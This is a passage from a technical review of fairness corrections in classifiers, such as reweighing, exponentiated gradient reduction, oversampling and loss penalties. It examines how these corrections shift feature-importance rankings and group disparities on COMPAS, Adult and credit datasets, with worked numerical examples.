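On COMPAS, race became more important after reweighing. Cesaro and Cozman link this increase to consistency and conclude that feature importance measures both individual and group fairness. Their account is hard to follow because they describe importance and consistency as inversely related but report that both rose on COMPAS.

The log-odds shift offers a simpler explanation. In the filtered COMPAS data, 52.3 per cent of Black defendants and 39.1 per cent of the others reoffended, a difference of 0.53 in log-odds. Reweighing moves the race coefficient by that amount. If the coefficient started smaller than about 0.27, half the shift, it ends up further from zero with the opposite sign, and race becomes more important.

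The starting value for race was probably small, because the model also had each defendant's age, number of prior offences and COMPAS score for violence, which account for much of the difference between the groups. The list of variables also includes "is_recid", which records whether the person reoffended at all. If the model used it as a feature, it would nearly reveal the two-year label, and race would have added almost nothing to the prediction.

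Reweighing can thus raise or lower the importance of the protected attribute while moving the groups' error rates in the same direction.

### Exponentiated gradient reduction

Reweighing uses one fixed set of weights and does not check the resulting classifier. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer et al., 2018) proposes a method that adjusts the weights until the classifier meets a chosen fairness constraint, such as equalized odds.

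1. Train a classifier on the original data.
2. Compare each group's true positive and false positive rates with the overall rates.
3. Increase a penalty for each gap that is too large. The penalties grow exponentially with the accumulated gaps, hence the method's name.
4. Convert the penalties into new example weights, and sometimes new labels, and train again.
5. Repeat until further rounds would bring little improvement, then combine the classifiers from all rounds.

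The fourth step assigns a cost to each decision. For a bank, refusing a borrower who repaid or approving one who defaulted has a cost of 1, and a correct decision has a cost of 0. The method then adds an adjustment to the cost of approving a borrower, with a separate adjustment for each combination of group and outcome. Each training example's new weight is the difference between the cost of approving and the cost of refusing, and its new label is the decision with the lower cost.

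In the loan table from the first section, the classifier approved women less often than men, both among those who repaid and among those who defaulted. The method would therefore lower the penalty for approving women and raise it for approving men. The next table shows one possible set of adjustments.

| Group and outcome | Adjustment | Cost of approving | Cost of refusing | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
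| Women who repaid | −0.36 | −0.36 | 1 | 1.36 |
| Men who repaid | +0.15 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Women who defaulted | −0.36 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Men who defaulted | +0.60 | 1.60 | 0 | 1.60 |

These are exactly Kamiran and Calders's weights for the same table. Agarwal and colleagues mention in a footnote that reweighing is one of the solutions their equalized odds costs can produce. Their method can also make larger adjustments in either direction. If the adjustment for women who defaulted were −1.50, the cost of approving them would be −0.50. This is lower than the cost of refusing them, so the method would relabel these women as having repaid and give them a weight of 0.50.

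The final model is a randomised mixture of the trained classifiers. For each prediction, the software picks one at random, with probabilities set during training. The same person can therefore get different predictions on repeated calls, as Fairlearn's documentation warns. The randomness allows more trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, but a bank may find it hard to justify to a customer.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method with logistic regression and boosted trees on Adult, COMPAS, a dataset of law students and Dutch census data. It generally matched or beat the alternatives, within statistical uncertainty. Reweighing gave good accuracy for the level of fairness it reached, but often left a substantial gap between groups.

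### Rankings on three datasets

Anderson and Visweswaran applied the method with an equalized odds constraint to COMPAS and two medical datasets, with race (Black or non-Black) as the protected attribute. One medical task was to predict urinary tract infections in feverish children aged two or younger. The data come from the development of UTICalc, a calculator that helps clinicians decide whether to take a urine sample with a catheter. Its first version was a logistic regression with race as one of five yes-or-no predictors, according to *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*. The other task was to predict major bleeding in patients with an irregular heartbeat who take anticoagulants.

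The table shows Spearman's rank correlation between the feature rankings before and after the correction, with accuracy before and after in brackets. Features are ranked by mean absolute Shapley value. The correlation is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Classifier | Urinary infection, 7 features | COMPAS, 9 features | Bleeding, 210 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.96 (73% → 64%) | 0.95 (75% → 74%) | 0.96 (68% → 68%) |
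| Random forest | 0.93 (71% → 65%) | 0.85 (74% → 72%) | 0.93 (99% → 99%) |
| Gradient boosting | 0.82 (75% → 62%) | 0.88 (74% → 73%) | 0.95 (98% → 98%) |
| Neural network | 0.61 (75% → 64%) | 0.67 (74% → 65%) | 0.91 (99% → 99%) |

On COMPAS, the correction reduced the equalized odds difference from 0.31–0.40 to 0.03–0.07 across the four classifiers. For logistic regression, this large improvement came with a drop of one percentage point in accuracy and little change in the feature ranking. With nine features, a rank correlation of 0.95 could mean that a single feature moved two places.

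There is a good reason for the logistic regression's stability. The method's weights depend only on group and label. As long as it doesn't change any labels, they therefore affect only the intercept and the race coefficient of a well-specified model, just as in reweighing. Averaging over the mixture does not alter this, because the Shapley values of an average score are the averages of the individual classifiers' Shapley values. In theory, then, race is the only feature whose importance changes, and the others keep their order. The infection data fit this well. With seven features, a correlation of 0.96 means that exactly two neighbouring features changed places, and race was one of the seven. (The published figures don't show whether it was involved.)

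Trees and neural networks have no separate coefficient to absorb the shift in log-odds, so their rankings can change more. But the neural network's correlations are low partly because it stopped predicting well. On the infection data, its true positive rate fell from 0.529 to 0.0145. Together with the other published figures, this means it detected 73 of 138 infections before the correction and 2 afterwards. A model that predicts almost no infections in any group has a small equalized odds difference, but it isn't clinically useful. Anderson and Visweswaran point out that only a network with poor predictive performance seemed able to satisfy the constraint.

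The other classifiers did little better on that dataset. The four corrected models were 62 to 65 per cent accurate. Predicting "no infection" for everyone would be 64 per cent accurate, since 138 of the 387 children in the test set had an infection. The logistic regression still ranked children by risk fairly well, with an AUC of 0.74 compared with 0.78 before the correction, so a different threshold might recover some of the lost accuracy.

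The bleeding results deserve less weight than the size of the dataset suggests. Only 2.3 per cent of the 24,468 patients, about 560 people, had a major bleed. Yet the logistic regression's accuracy, precision and true positive rate imply that about half of the 15,959 test records were bleeds, so the test set must contain repeated or synthetic cases. If the researchers balanced the data before splitting it, copies of the same patient could be in both the training and test sets, which would explain why the more flexible models were 98 or 99 per cent accurate. The equalized odds difference was also at most 0.08 before the correction, so there was little to correct and one would expect the rankings to be stable.

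### A test that answers a different question

Anderson and Visweswaran conclude that fairness corrections can significantly alter feature rankings, especially in complex models. The correlations offer some support for this, but the significance tests don't. Each test's null hypothesis was that the rankings before and after correction have zero correlation, and when a test failed to reject it, they marked the two rankings as significantly different. But failing to show that two rankings are related is not evidence that they differ. With only seven or nine features, the test often lacks the power to detect even a close relationship.

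This leads to odd results. The random forest's correlation of 0.93 on the infection data counts as a significant difference at the 0.001 level. The neural network's correlation of 0.76 among non-Black patients in the bleeding data counts as stable, because that comparison has 210 features, and with that many, any correlation above about 0.23 would count as stable.

The p-values are also based on only seven observations, because the observations here are features, not patients. The documentation of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, warns that the usual formula for this test is accurate only above 500 observations and suggests a permutation test for small samples. Seven features have 5,040 possible orders, and seven of these are either identical to the original or differ from it by one swap of neighbours. The exact two-sided p-value for a single swap is therefore 14 / 5,040,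 or 0.0028. Because this is above 0.001, even the smallest possible change would count as a significant difference under an exact test. A single swap gives a correlation of 0.96, and the paper leaves correlations of 0.96 unmarked, which suggests that it used the approximate formula.

A more useful comparison would first measure how much the feature ranking varies without any correction, by retraining the original model on many resampled versions of the data. If the corrected model's ranking differs from the original by more than this, the correction has probably changed it.

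The mixture's random decisions could also add noise to the Shapley values. Anderson and Visweswaran do not specify whether they explained these decisions or the mixture's average prediction. If they explained the random decisions, a feature's estimated Shapley value would vary even if the model stayed the same.

### Does a correction spread importance over more features?

Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers*, simulated a society of loan applicants in two groups. The privileged group was wealthier on average and more likely to have a job, a car and a house. The researchers created 16 scenarios by varying the relative size of the groups and the lender's prejudice. In most of them, the lender raised the privileged group's scores and lowered the other group's by up to 60 per cent.

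The researchers compared reweighing with exponentiated gradient reduction, using either a demographic parity or an equalized odds constraint for the latter. For boosted trees trained on all the data at once, the demographic parity constraint gave the fairest results in all 16 scenarios. Reweighing ranked second in nine, but it improved fairness only modestly, and predictive performance fell each time.

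Before the correction, Shapley values for single features and for pairs of features acting together showed that a few features dominated, such as an applicant's loan history. After it, the contributions were spread over more features and pairs, and some changed from positive to negative. In the most biased scenario, however, the strongest pair kept its influence, apparently because it was essential to the model.

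The spread may come partly from the mixture itself, since an average of classifiers that rely on different features relies a little on all of them. A similar spread should not appear in a well-specified logistic regression with a group column, where the classifiers differ mainly in how they use that column. The evidence is thin because the plots cover only one randomly chosen applicant for each of the two training modes, and all the models were trees.

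A correction can also increase the role of features associated with the protected attribute. Neufang, Akhrif and Beyan (2026), in *Gender bias in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, corrected a logistic regression with the Disparate Impact Remover. Afterwards, more of the gender-related features, such as caregiving and retirement, contributed significantly to the predictions for both men and women. This result is based on eight patients whom the model misclassified before the correction and classified correctly after it. The original model also had almost no measured gap between the sexes, so there was little bias to remove.

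### What a ranking hides

In the logistic regression on COMPAS, treatment changes a great deal while the ranking stays almost the same. The ranking can even stay identical. Suppose a model of reoffending has a coefficient of 0.27 on being Black, and reweighing subtracts the crude difference of 0.53, which makes the new coefficient about −0.27. The mean absolute Shapley value of race does not change, and if the other coefficients are also unchanged, the rank correlation is exactly 1.

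Yet reweighing reversed the effect of race on the model's predictions. A Black defendant's predicted odds of reoffending went from about 30 per cent higher than those of a white defendant with the same record to almost a quarter lower.

The signed difference D shows the change that the ranking misses, because D changes sign. But it covers only the protected attribute's own contribution and misses effects that reach the groups through proxies. (*Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) uses a different calculation, in which Shapley values divide up the gap between groups.) Another option is to compare signs across all the important features. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) defines sign agreement as the share of top features that appear in both explanations and push the prediction in the same direction in each. Signed rank agreement is stricter and also requires the features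 to have the same rank.

Both measures depend on how many top features the analyst includes. In the Adult example, race ranked 17th before reweighing and below 20th afterwards, so a comparison of the ten most important features would not have shown its change of sign.

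## Oversampling one group of women in credit default data

The methods described so far change the training data to treat groups more equally, or at least to balance the labels. In *Analyzing Data Bias through Data Augmentation*, Porphirio, dos Santos and colleagues (2025) deliberately made their data less balanced by oversampling one small group of defaulters, to see how much this would distort different kinds of model.

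They used the Taiwanese credit card data that Cesaro and Cozman had also studied. It covers 30,000 clients in 2005, and the task is to predict who will default the following month. About 22 per cent do. According to Le Quy and colleagues, 24.2 per cent of the men and 20.8 per cent of the women default. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) found that most models trained on the unaltered data pass statistical tests of fairness between the sexes, and inferred that sex has no significant correlation with default. The correlation is weak but statistically significant, since a difference of 3.4 percentage points among 30,000 people is about seven standard errors.

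### The experiment

Porphirio and colleagues oversampled single women with a high school education who defaulted, a group of 154 among the 21,000 clients in the training set. They enlarged the group in three ways. The first copied clients at random, and the other two used the SMOTE variant for data with both numeric and categorical features, once with default settings and once with fewer neighbours and a target of about 5,000 clients, 32 times the original number. The clients that SMOTE starts from and their neighbours are all single women with a high school education, so the synthetic clients share these traits and differ mainly in their financial records.

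Six of the models were linear or nearly so: logistic regression, a version of it trained by stochastic gradient descent, three models that penalise large coefficients in different ways (ridge, lasso and elastic net), and a single-layer perceptron, a very small neural network. For comparison, the researchers trained XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and a support vector machine. The support vector machine used a radial kernel, which can draw curved boundaries, and they did not test a linear one.

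Before oversampling, the linear models detected a slightly smaller share of the women who defaulted than of the men who did. Afterwards they predicted default for women much more often. Their true positive rate for women rose substantially, but the false positive rate rose for both sexes and accuracy fell. The gaps between the sexes grew in most of the linear models and stayed small in XGBoost and the radial SVM. The worst case was the perceptron with SMOTE, which had a demographic parity difference of 0.24 and a true positive rate gap of 0.26. A positive prediction is bad for the client here, although the paper describes being selected as the favourable outcome. Oversampling therefore means refusing credit to more women, both those who would have defaulted and those who would have paid.

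### High school rises and sex falls

The table ranks the features by permutation importance, with the importance in brackets. There are about 30 features, because each category of education and marital status has its own column.

| Model and training data | High school | Single | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, original | 27 (−0.001) | 26 (−0.001) | 17 (0.001) |
| Logistic regression, copies | 2 (0.020) | 27 (−0.005) | 29 (−0.007) |
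| Logistic regression, SMOTE | 2 (0.014) | 12 (0.001) | 30 (−0.005) |
| Logistic regression, SMOTE to about 5,000 | 2 (0.013) | 23 (−0.001) | 30 (−0.005) |
| XGBoost, original | 21 (0.000) | 17 (0.000) | 20 (0.000) |
| XGBoost, copies | 8 (0.007) | 18 (0.003) | 30 (−0.002) |
| XGBoost, SMOTE | 10 (0.004) | 15 (0.002) | 30 (−0.001) |
| Radial SVM, original | 19 (0.000) | 30 (0.000) | 29 (0.000) |
| Radial SVM, copies | 5 (0.008) | 15 (0.002) | 19 (0.001) |
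| Radial SVM, SMOTE | 6 (0.009) | 15 (0.002) | 28 (0.000) |

Ridge, lasso and elastic net gave almost the same figures as logistic regression. Porphirio and colleagues write that being single also entered the top ten in most linear models, but their figures show this only for the perceptron and the model trained by stochastic gradient descent. They also write that sex had a negative score in every oversampled case, but the radial SVM trained on copies is an exception.

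In logistic regression, the score for sex grew in magnitude from 0.001 to as much as 0.007, which suggests that the model uses sex more than before, even though sex fell from 17th place to 29th or 30th. The ranking sorts signed scores, so the feature with the most negative score comes last, while a feature that the model ignored would score zero and rank somewhere in the middle. Sex ranked last in the perceptron with SMOTE, which had the largest gap between the sexes.

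### What a negative permutation importance means

A negative score means the model performs better when the feature's values are shuffled. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a model that treats a feature and the outcome as positively correlated when they are negatively correlated.

Oversampling creates this situation. If the training set has the same proportions as the full dataset, it contains about 12,680 women, of whom 2,640 defaulted. Enlarging the group of 154 to 5,000 adds 4,846 records of women who defaulted, which raises women's default rate from 21 to 43 per cent. Men's rate stays at 24 per cent. A model trained on these data learns to predict a higher risk for women, although among real clients women default less often than men. Shuffling the sex column improves the predictions because the penalty for being a woman no longer falls specifically on women.

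For a linear model with squared error as the loss, a formula from Fisher and colleagues makes this precise. If β is the coefficient on a feature X and Y is the outcome, then

rise in error after shuffling = 2β × [Cov(Y, X) − Cov(rest of the score, X)]

Suppose X is 1 for women and the rest of the score is unrelated to sex. In the unaltered data, the covariance between being a woman and defaulting is 0.604 × 0.396 × (0.208 − 0.242) = −0.0081. If a model lowers women's predicted risk by 3.4 percentage points, matching the gap in the real data, the importance of sex is 2 × (−0.034) × (−0.0081) = 0.0006. If a model instead raises their predicted risk by 10 points, the importance is −0.0016. The second model's coefficient is about three times as large in magnitude, and the model treats women much worse, but sex would rank lower by signed importance.

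The result depends on shuffling the sex column in unaltered data. In the oversampled training data, women default more often, so shuffling the column there would worsen the predictions and give sex a positive score. The negative scores are therefore a sign that the researchers computed importance on clients they had not oversampled. That was the right choice for judging how the model would treat real clients, but it also means that the score reflects both how strongly the model uses sex and whether this use is correct for the people in the test.

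High school education probably has a positive score because clients with that education default somewhat more often in reality. The model exaggerates the difference, but its direction is correct.

Small negative scores can also be noise. A useless feature scores slightly above or below zero depending on the shuffle, so SLDS LMU's lecture slides *Interpretable Machine Learning* recommend averaging over several shuffles. The paper does not report how much its scores vary between shuffles. If the scores are drops in accuracy, −0.001 corresponds to about 9 of the 9,000 remaining clients and −0.007 to 63. But the paper does not name its performance measure, and the scikit-learn manual page *Permutation feature importance* warns that the choice of measure can be critical when one class is rare. Logistic regression, ridge, lasso and elastic net agree, but this adds little reassurance because they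 are nearly the same model trained on the same data.

Shuffling one category at a time also leaves some clients with two levels of education and others with none, combinations that never occurred in training. The scores for "high school" and "single" are therefore less reliable than the score for sex.

A negative score is still a useful warning. Fisher and colleagues show that when a model has a negative score for a feature, there is often another model that performs at least as well without relying on that feature. Deleting the column and retraining may not produce that model, because proxies for the feature remain in the data. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) predicted the sex of the Taiwanese clients from their other features with an AUC of up to 0.65, relying most on age, then marital status. They take this as proof of deeply embedded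 gender signals. An AUC of 0.65 is clearly better than chance (0.5), but too low to identify a client's sex reliably.

### Why the linear models changed more

Porphirio and colleagues say the models differ because linear models fit direct, proportional relationships and so attach the distortion to the sensitive attributes. Interactions between traits give a more exact explanation. The oversampled defaulters share three traits, and a flexible model can raise the predicted risk for people with all three without changing anyone else's. A linear model without interaction terms has no coefficient for the combination, so it can raise that group's score only through the separate coefficients on "woman", "single" and "high school", each of which also applies to everyone else with that trait.

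An invented example with two traits shows the effect. A bank has 10,000 clients, half of them women. In each sex, 15 per cent have only a high school education, and 20 per cent of every group default. There are thus 150 women with a high school education who defaulted, and an analyst copies them until there are 2,400. The default rate in their group rises to 80 per cent, and a logistic regression trained on the result makes these predictions:

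| Group | Real default rate | Rate in the altered data | Predicted by logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, high school | 20% | 80% | 72% |
| Men, high school | 20% | 20% | 54% |
| Women, other education | 20% | 20% | 26% |
| Men, other education | 20% | 20% | 14% |

The analyst altered only the first group, but the predictions for all four changed. The coefficient on high school rose from 0 to 1.97, and the coefficient on being a woman rose from 0 to 0.77. High school gained more because fewer clients have a high school education than are women, so the copies make up a much larger share of the high school group and change its default rate more. This fits the Taiwanese results, where high school rose to second place. The higher predictions for men with a high school education may also help explain why the false positive rate rose for both sexes.

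If the logistic regression included an interaction term for women with a high school education, it would reproduce the third column exactly, and the difference between women's and men's average predicted risk in the original population would be 9 points instead of 13. But a larger difference in average risk does not always mean a larger gap in decisions. At a threshold of 50 per cent, the model without the interaction flags everyone with a high school education, so both sexes have the same rate of positive predictions. The model with the interaction flags only the women in that group, which creates a gap of 15 points between the sexes' rates. In real data, payment records spread clients' scores over a wide range, so raising every woman's score moves some women at every level of education across the threshold.

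The perceptron's gap of 24 points is better evidence that the linear models extend the pattern to other women. If single women with a high school education default about as often as other women, the training set contains roughly 740 of them, or 6 per cent of all women. A model that changed its predictions for this group alone could raise women's rate of positive predictions by at most about 6 points, so most of the perceptron's gap must come from women outside the group.

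The explanation is plausible, but the study did not separate it from other possible causes. XGBoost and the radial SVM also predicted better than the linear models, possibly because they made better use of payment history, and this could have made them rely less on demographic features. Two further experiments would help separate the causes. The first is to add the missing interaction terms to the logistic regression and see whether the gap shrinks. The second is to restrict XGBoost to single-split trees, which cannot represent interactions, and see whether its gap grows.

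The nonlinear models were also less stable than the paper suggests. High school rose from 21st to 8th place in XGBoost and from 19th to 5th in the radial SVM, though its scores were at most about half those in the linear models. The nonlinear models' main advantage was that the scores for sex, and the gaps between the sexes, stayed small.

### SMOTE on a whole class

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* reached what looks like the opposite result. The study used SMOTE to add synthetic bad borrowers to the German Credit data until they were as common as good ones, then compared gradient boosting models trained with and without the additions. The two models' rankings of 48 features by mean absolute Shapley value had a rank correlation of 0.96, and the leading features, such as checking account status, kept their order. The study suggests that SMOTE leaves what the model has learned largely intact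 and damages only the scale of its probabilities.

On this dataset, however, even the damage to the probabilities was small. The study measured it by sorting predictions into ten bands and comparing the average predicted probability in each band with the actual share of bad borrowers. The average difference rose from 0.093 to 0.100 with SMOTE, compared with 0.181 when the study discarded good borrowers instead. (These figures are averages over gradient boosting and a random forest.)

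The two studies used different kinds of model, but which borrowers they oversampled probably matters more. In German Credit, the synthetic borrowers come from the whole class of bad borrowers, which grows from 300 to 700. Balancing the classes this way should leave even a logistic regression's feature ranking fairly stable. Porphirio and colleagues instead oversampled a group defined by three traits, which creates new associations between those traits and default. The ranking did change in their XGBoost model, which also uses gradient boosting.

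Navya and colleagues instead balanced the whole class of defaulters in the Taiwanese data, using weights, SMOTE or undersampling, and trained logistic regression and XGBoost models with two sets of features. The gaps between the sexes were small in all twelve combinations. This is weak evidence because the models were only 76 to 78 per cent accurate, no better than predicting "no default" for everyone, and models that rarely predict default have small gaps anyway.

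The German Credit study's encoding may also have helped keep the ranking stable. The study turned every category into a yes-or-no column before applying SMOTE. If it used plain SMOTE, many synthetic borrowers would have fractions in those columns, so a decision tree could separate them from the real ones and leave its predictions for real people almost unchanged. The study's results on Adult fit this explanation. Copying high earners raised the error in the probabilities from 0.022 to 0.050, but SMOTE raised it only to 0.024. The SMOTE variant that Porphirio and colleagues used keeps categories whole, so their models could not separate synthetic clients from real ones in this way.

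The comparison of rankings covers only one dataset, and the study calls it an initial check. A rank correlation of 0.96 across 48 features also does not rule out a large change in a single feature. The correlation would be the same if one feature rose from 27th to 2nd place, as high school did in the Taiwanese logistic regression, and the others kept their order. The leading features in German Credit kept their places, so none rose to 2nd, but a feature lower down could have moved just as far.

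## Removing the importance of sex without removing the disparity

Fair oversampling lowered both the coefficient on sex and the gap between men and women, but this does not show whether the first change caused the second. Two studies from 2020 kept the data unchanged and added a term to the loss that penalized reliance on a protected attribute. This made it possible to lower the attribute's importance directly and measure the effect on the groups.

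### A penalty on one feature

Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn’t Trust Me*, took neural networks that they had already trained and trained them for 100 more steps with this loss:

new loss = log loss + 3 × average absolute slope of the log loss along the protected attribute

The slope is how fast a person's loss would change if the recorded value of the attribute changed slightly. The networks had zero to nine hidden layers, and a network with none is a logistic regression. The datasets were Adult, German Credit, COMPAS and a bank's marketing records.

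The penalty reduced the measured importance of sex, as intended. In networks with five hidden layers trained on Adult, SHAP ranked sex among the five most important features for about 3,800 people in the training data before the extra steps, and for almost nobody afterwards. Five other explanation methods showed similar falls. Averaged over all depths, accuracy on the Adult test data dropped by 2.7 percentage points and about 10 per cent of the predictions changed. For race in COMPAS, accuracy dropped by the same amount and 18 per cent of the predictions changed.

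Reducing the importance of the protected attribute had no consistent effect on fairness. Across ten combinations of dataset and protected attribute, and six fairness measures, some gaps grew, some shrank and some hardly changed. In an earlier workshop version, Dimanov and colleagues state that the penalty consistently made the simpler networks more unfair. But the chart for those networks shows the change in absolute unfairness on a scale from −0.35 to 0.05, where negative values should mean less unfairness. The evidence from the models closest to linear classifiers is therefore unclear.

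A small example in the paper shows that the gap between groups can be as large as possible even when a feature has zero importance. Five people apply for something, four of them mature and one young, and the model ignores age. It accepts the two deserving mature applicants and rejects the two undeserving ones, but it also rejects the young applicant, who was deserving. The true positive rate is therefore 100 per cent for mature people and 0 per cent for the young.

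In logistic regression, the slope of the log loss along a feature is (p − y) × β, where β is the feature's coefficient, so the penalty equals 3 × |β| × the average of |p − y|. If sex is a 0/1 column, moving β away from zero reduces the log loss at a rate of at most the average of |p − y|, while the penalty grows at three times that average. The new loss therefore has a minimum where β is zero and the other coefficients are what they would be if the analyst had deleted the column, so for a linear classifier the method amounts to fairness through unawareness.

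A neural network can also satisfy the penalty with a function that is flat near each of the two values of sex but differs between them. Dimanov and colleagues suspect that their networks did this, because these networks predicted better than ones trained with the attribute held constant. A linear classifier has the same slope everywhere, so a coefficient of zero means that it ignores the sex column.

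### The same test on Adult

Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) closed that loophole in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 units on the Adult dataset, and penalised the difference between its outputs for the same person with sex set to male and to female.

After retraining, the output no longer depended on the sex column, but the demographic parity difference fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. Test accuracy stayed the same, and more than 98 per cent of the predictions were identical. The importance of marital status and relationship rose. Adult's relationship column has values such as "husband" and "wife", so the network could infer the sex of most married people without the sex column. These figures are from 2020 and cover one small network, but the reason for them applies more generally.

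Begley and colleagues also corrected the original network for demographic parity, using a training method in which a second network acts as an adversary. The corrected network relied on sex to close the gap on Adult, with the contributions of sex and relationship almost exactly offsetting those of marital status and the other features. The network that ignored sex had kept nearly the whole gap. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2021), in *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?*, point out that many fairness methods use the protected attribute deliberately. They write that an importance of zero "might even be alarming rather than reassuring".

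Closing the gap also reduced accuracy fairly little. With exponentiated gradient reduction, the best accuracy that Begley and colleagues observed on Adult was 84.7 per cent when they allowed a demographic parity difference of 0.10, and 83.3 per cent when they allowed 0.01. This drop of 1.4 points is about half the drop that Dimanov and colleagues saw when they hid the importance of sex in their networks, though the comparison is rough because the set-ups differ.

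### Dividing the gap among the features

Ordinary importance scores explain predictions or accuracy. Begley and colleagues proposed fairness Shapley values, which explain the gap between groups. The method first gives each person's prediction f(x) a sign and a weight that depend on the person's group:

- in the first group, g = f(x) / (share of people in the first group)
- in the second group, g = −f(x) / (share of people in the second group)

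The average of g over everyone is the first group's average prediction minus the second's, which is the demographic parity difference. In the loan table from the first section, 60 per cent of the borrowers are men, so an approval counts as 1 / 0.6 = 1.67 for a man and −1 / 0.4 = −2.5 for a woman. With 480 approved men and 200 approved women among 1,000 borrowers, the average is (800 − 500) / 1,000 = 0.30.

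The method then divides this average among the features. It replaces all of a person's feature values with those of random people but keeps the sign and weight of the person's real group. Both groups now have the same average prediction, so the average of g is zero. The method then restores the real values one feature at a time and averages the resulting changes in g. SHAP does the same for a single prediction, but here the average is over all people. Once every value is restored, the average of g equals the demographic parity difference, so the features' shares add up to it.

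For a linear score, each feature's share is its coefficient times the difference between the groups' means for that feature. The earlier calculation for marriage and sex used this formula. After fair oversampling, being married had a positive share and being male had a negative one, and the two nearly cancelled out.

If a model relies on a proxy instead of sex but makes the same predictions, the gap stays the same, so the other features' contributions to it must rise by as much as the contribution of sex falls. Begley and colleagues found that in the retrained network, sex contributed nothing, marital status and relationship contributed more than before, and the total contribution of all features had hardly changed.

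The total is harder to manipulate than a single share, but it compares average probabilities rather than decisions. Suppose a model gives every man a 70 per cent chance of repaying and every woman 30 per cent, which makes the total 0.40. If someone changes these figures to 51 and 49 per cent, the total falls to 0.02, but a bank with a threshold of 50 per cent still accepts every man and refuses every woman. An auditor can avoid this problem by applying the method to the yes-or-no decisions.

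The auditor could also get the total by comparing the two groups directly. The method adds a breakdown by feature, which depends on how it fills in missing features. Taking them from random people creates unrealistic combinations, such as female husbands. Begley and colleagues consider it more natural to take them from people who share the features already revealed. Sex could then receive a share of the total even if its coefficient is zero, because revealing it changes the expected marital status.

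### Correlated features share the credit

When two features carry much of the same information, many pairs of coefficients predict almost equally well. For example, in a country that conscripts most men, a logistic regression might predict who has a high income from two yes-or-no features, being male and having served in the army. In this example, 450 of 500 men and 50 of 500 women served. High earners make up 60 per cent of the men who served, 30 per cent of the women who did not, and 44 per cent of each remaining group (men who did not serve and women who did).

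| Features in the model | Coefficient on male | Coefficient on service | Log loss per person | Accuracy | Gap in average prediction | Gap in positive predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex only | 1.12 | none | 0.651 | 63.5% | 27.0 points | 100 points |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.646 | 64.1% | 27.0 points | 90 points |
| Service only | none | 1.12 | 0.651 | 63.5% | 21.6 points | 80 points |

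The coefficient on being male falls from 1.12 to zero, while the log loss changes by less than 1 per cent. Four fifths of the gap remains in the model that does not use sex as an input. An auditor looking only at that coefficient would rate the second model as about half as biased as the first, although both have the same gap in average prediction.

The data determine the sum of the two coefficients well, because 900 people either have both traits or have neither. How that sum is split depends on the other 100. If five more of the men without service and five fewer of the women with service had high incomes, the coefficient on being male in the second model would rise from 0.63 to 1.04, and the one on service would drop to 0.22. Differences of this size can easily arise by chance. The split also depends on the penalty, since an L2 penalty tends to divide the sum evenly and a penalty that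 favours zeros tends to assign it all to one feature. When reweighting or oversampling changes the coefficient on sex, it may therefore have done little more than change how the sum is divided between the two features.

### Suppressor variables

A feature can also have a large coefficient without being related to the label. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues drew attention to these features in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a minimal example. The first feature is a signal plus a disturbance, x₁ = s + d, and the second is the disturbance alone, x₂ = d. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best coefficients are 1 and −1, even though x₂ contains no signal.

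A protected attribute can play this role. In an example from *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model has to correct for age. Suppose normal blood pressure rises by 0.5 units a year and the score is 0.1 × blood pressure − 0.05 × age. On average, 70-year-olds get 1.5 more than 40-year-olds from blood pressure and 1.5 less from age, so the two groups have the same average score. If an analyst removes age because its coefficient looks suspicious, the older group's average score becomes higher, although its members are no more likely to be ill.

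*Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) notes that an informative feature may also get a coefficient of zero when other features suffice, especially under a penalty that favours zeros. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) concludes from examples like these that linear models are harder to interpret than many people assume.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows that permutation importance can also assign importance to suppressors, so it does not solve the problem. Haufe and colleagues instead replace each coefficient with the covariance between the feature and the model's score, which is zero for age in the blood pressure example.

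For a protected attribute coded as 0 or 1, the covariance with the model's score equals the product of the two groups' shares of the population and the difference between their average scores. In the model that uses only army service, it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.22 for sex, even though sex is not in the model. Using the covariance in place of misleading coefficients therefore means, for sex, measuring the gap between men's and women's average scores.

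### Equally good models that differ in their reliance

The army example has two features and three models. Fisher and colleagues examined the same problem in a much larger family of flexible kernel-based models that predict the COMPAS tool's own risk score from public records. Among the models that predicted well, shuffling race and sex multiplied the loss by anywhere from 1.00 to 1.56. An analyst could therefore truthfully present either a good model that does not rely on race and sex at all or one that relies on them considerably.

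*Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) recommends using a model that does not rely on race or sex if one exists among the nearly equally accurate models, since the loss of accuracy is arguably negligible. In the army example, this would mean choosing the model based on service alone, which still has a gap of 80 points in positive predictions. It would be safer to measure the gap in every nearly equally accurate model and choose the one with the smallest gap.

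Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional score, which shuffles a feature only among people who have the same values for all the others. This avoids impossible combinations such as female husbands. But it measures only the information that the other features lack, so a low score for sex may simply mean that its proxies predict it well.

### Where importance scores do help

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, reached more favourable conclusions. They studied language models that detect hate speech in online comments, so the features are words. In each comment that mentioned a race, gender or religion, they replaced the group's name with another group's and recorded how much the predicted probability changed. They then checked whether explanation methods gave the group words more importance in comments where the change was large.

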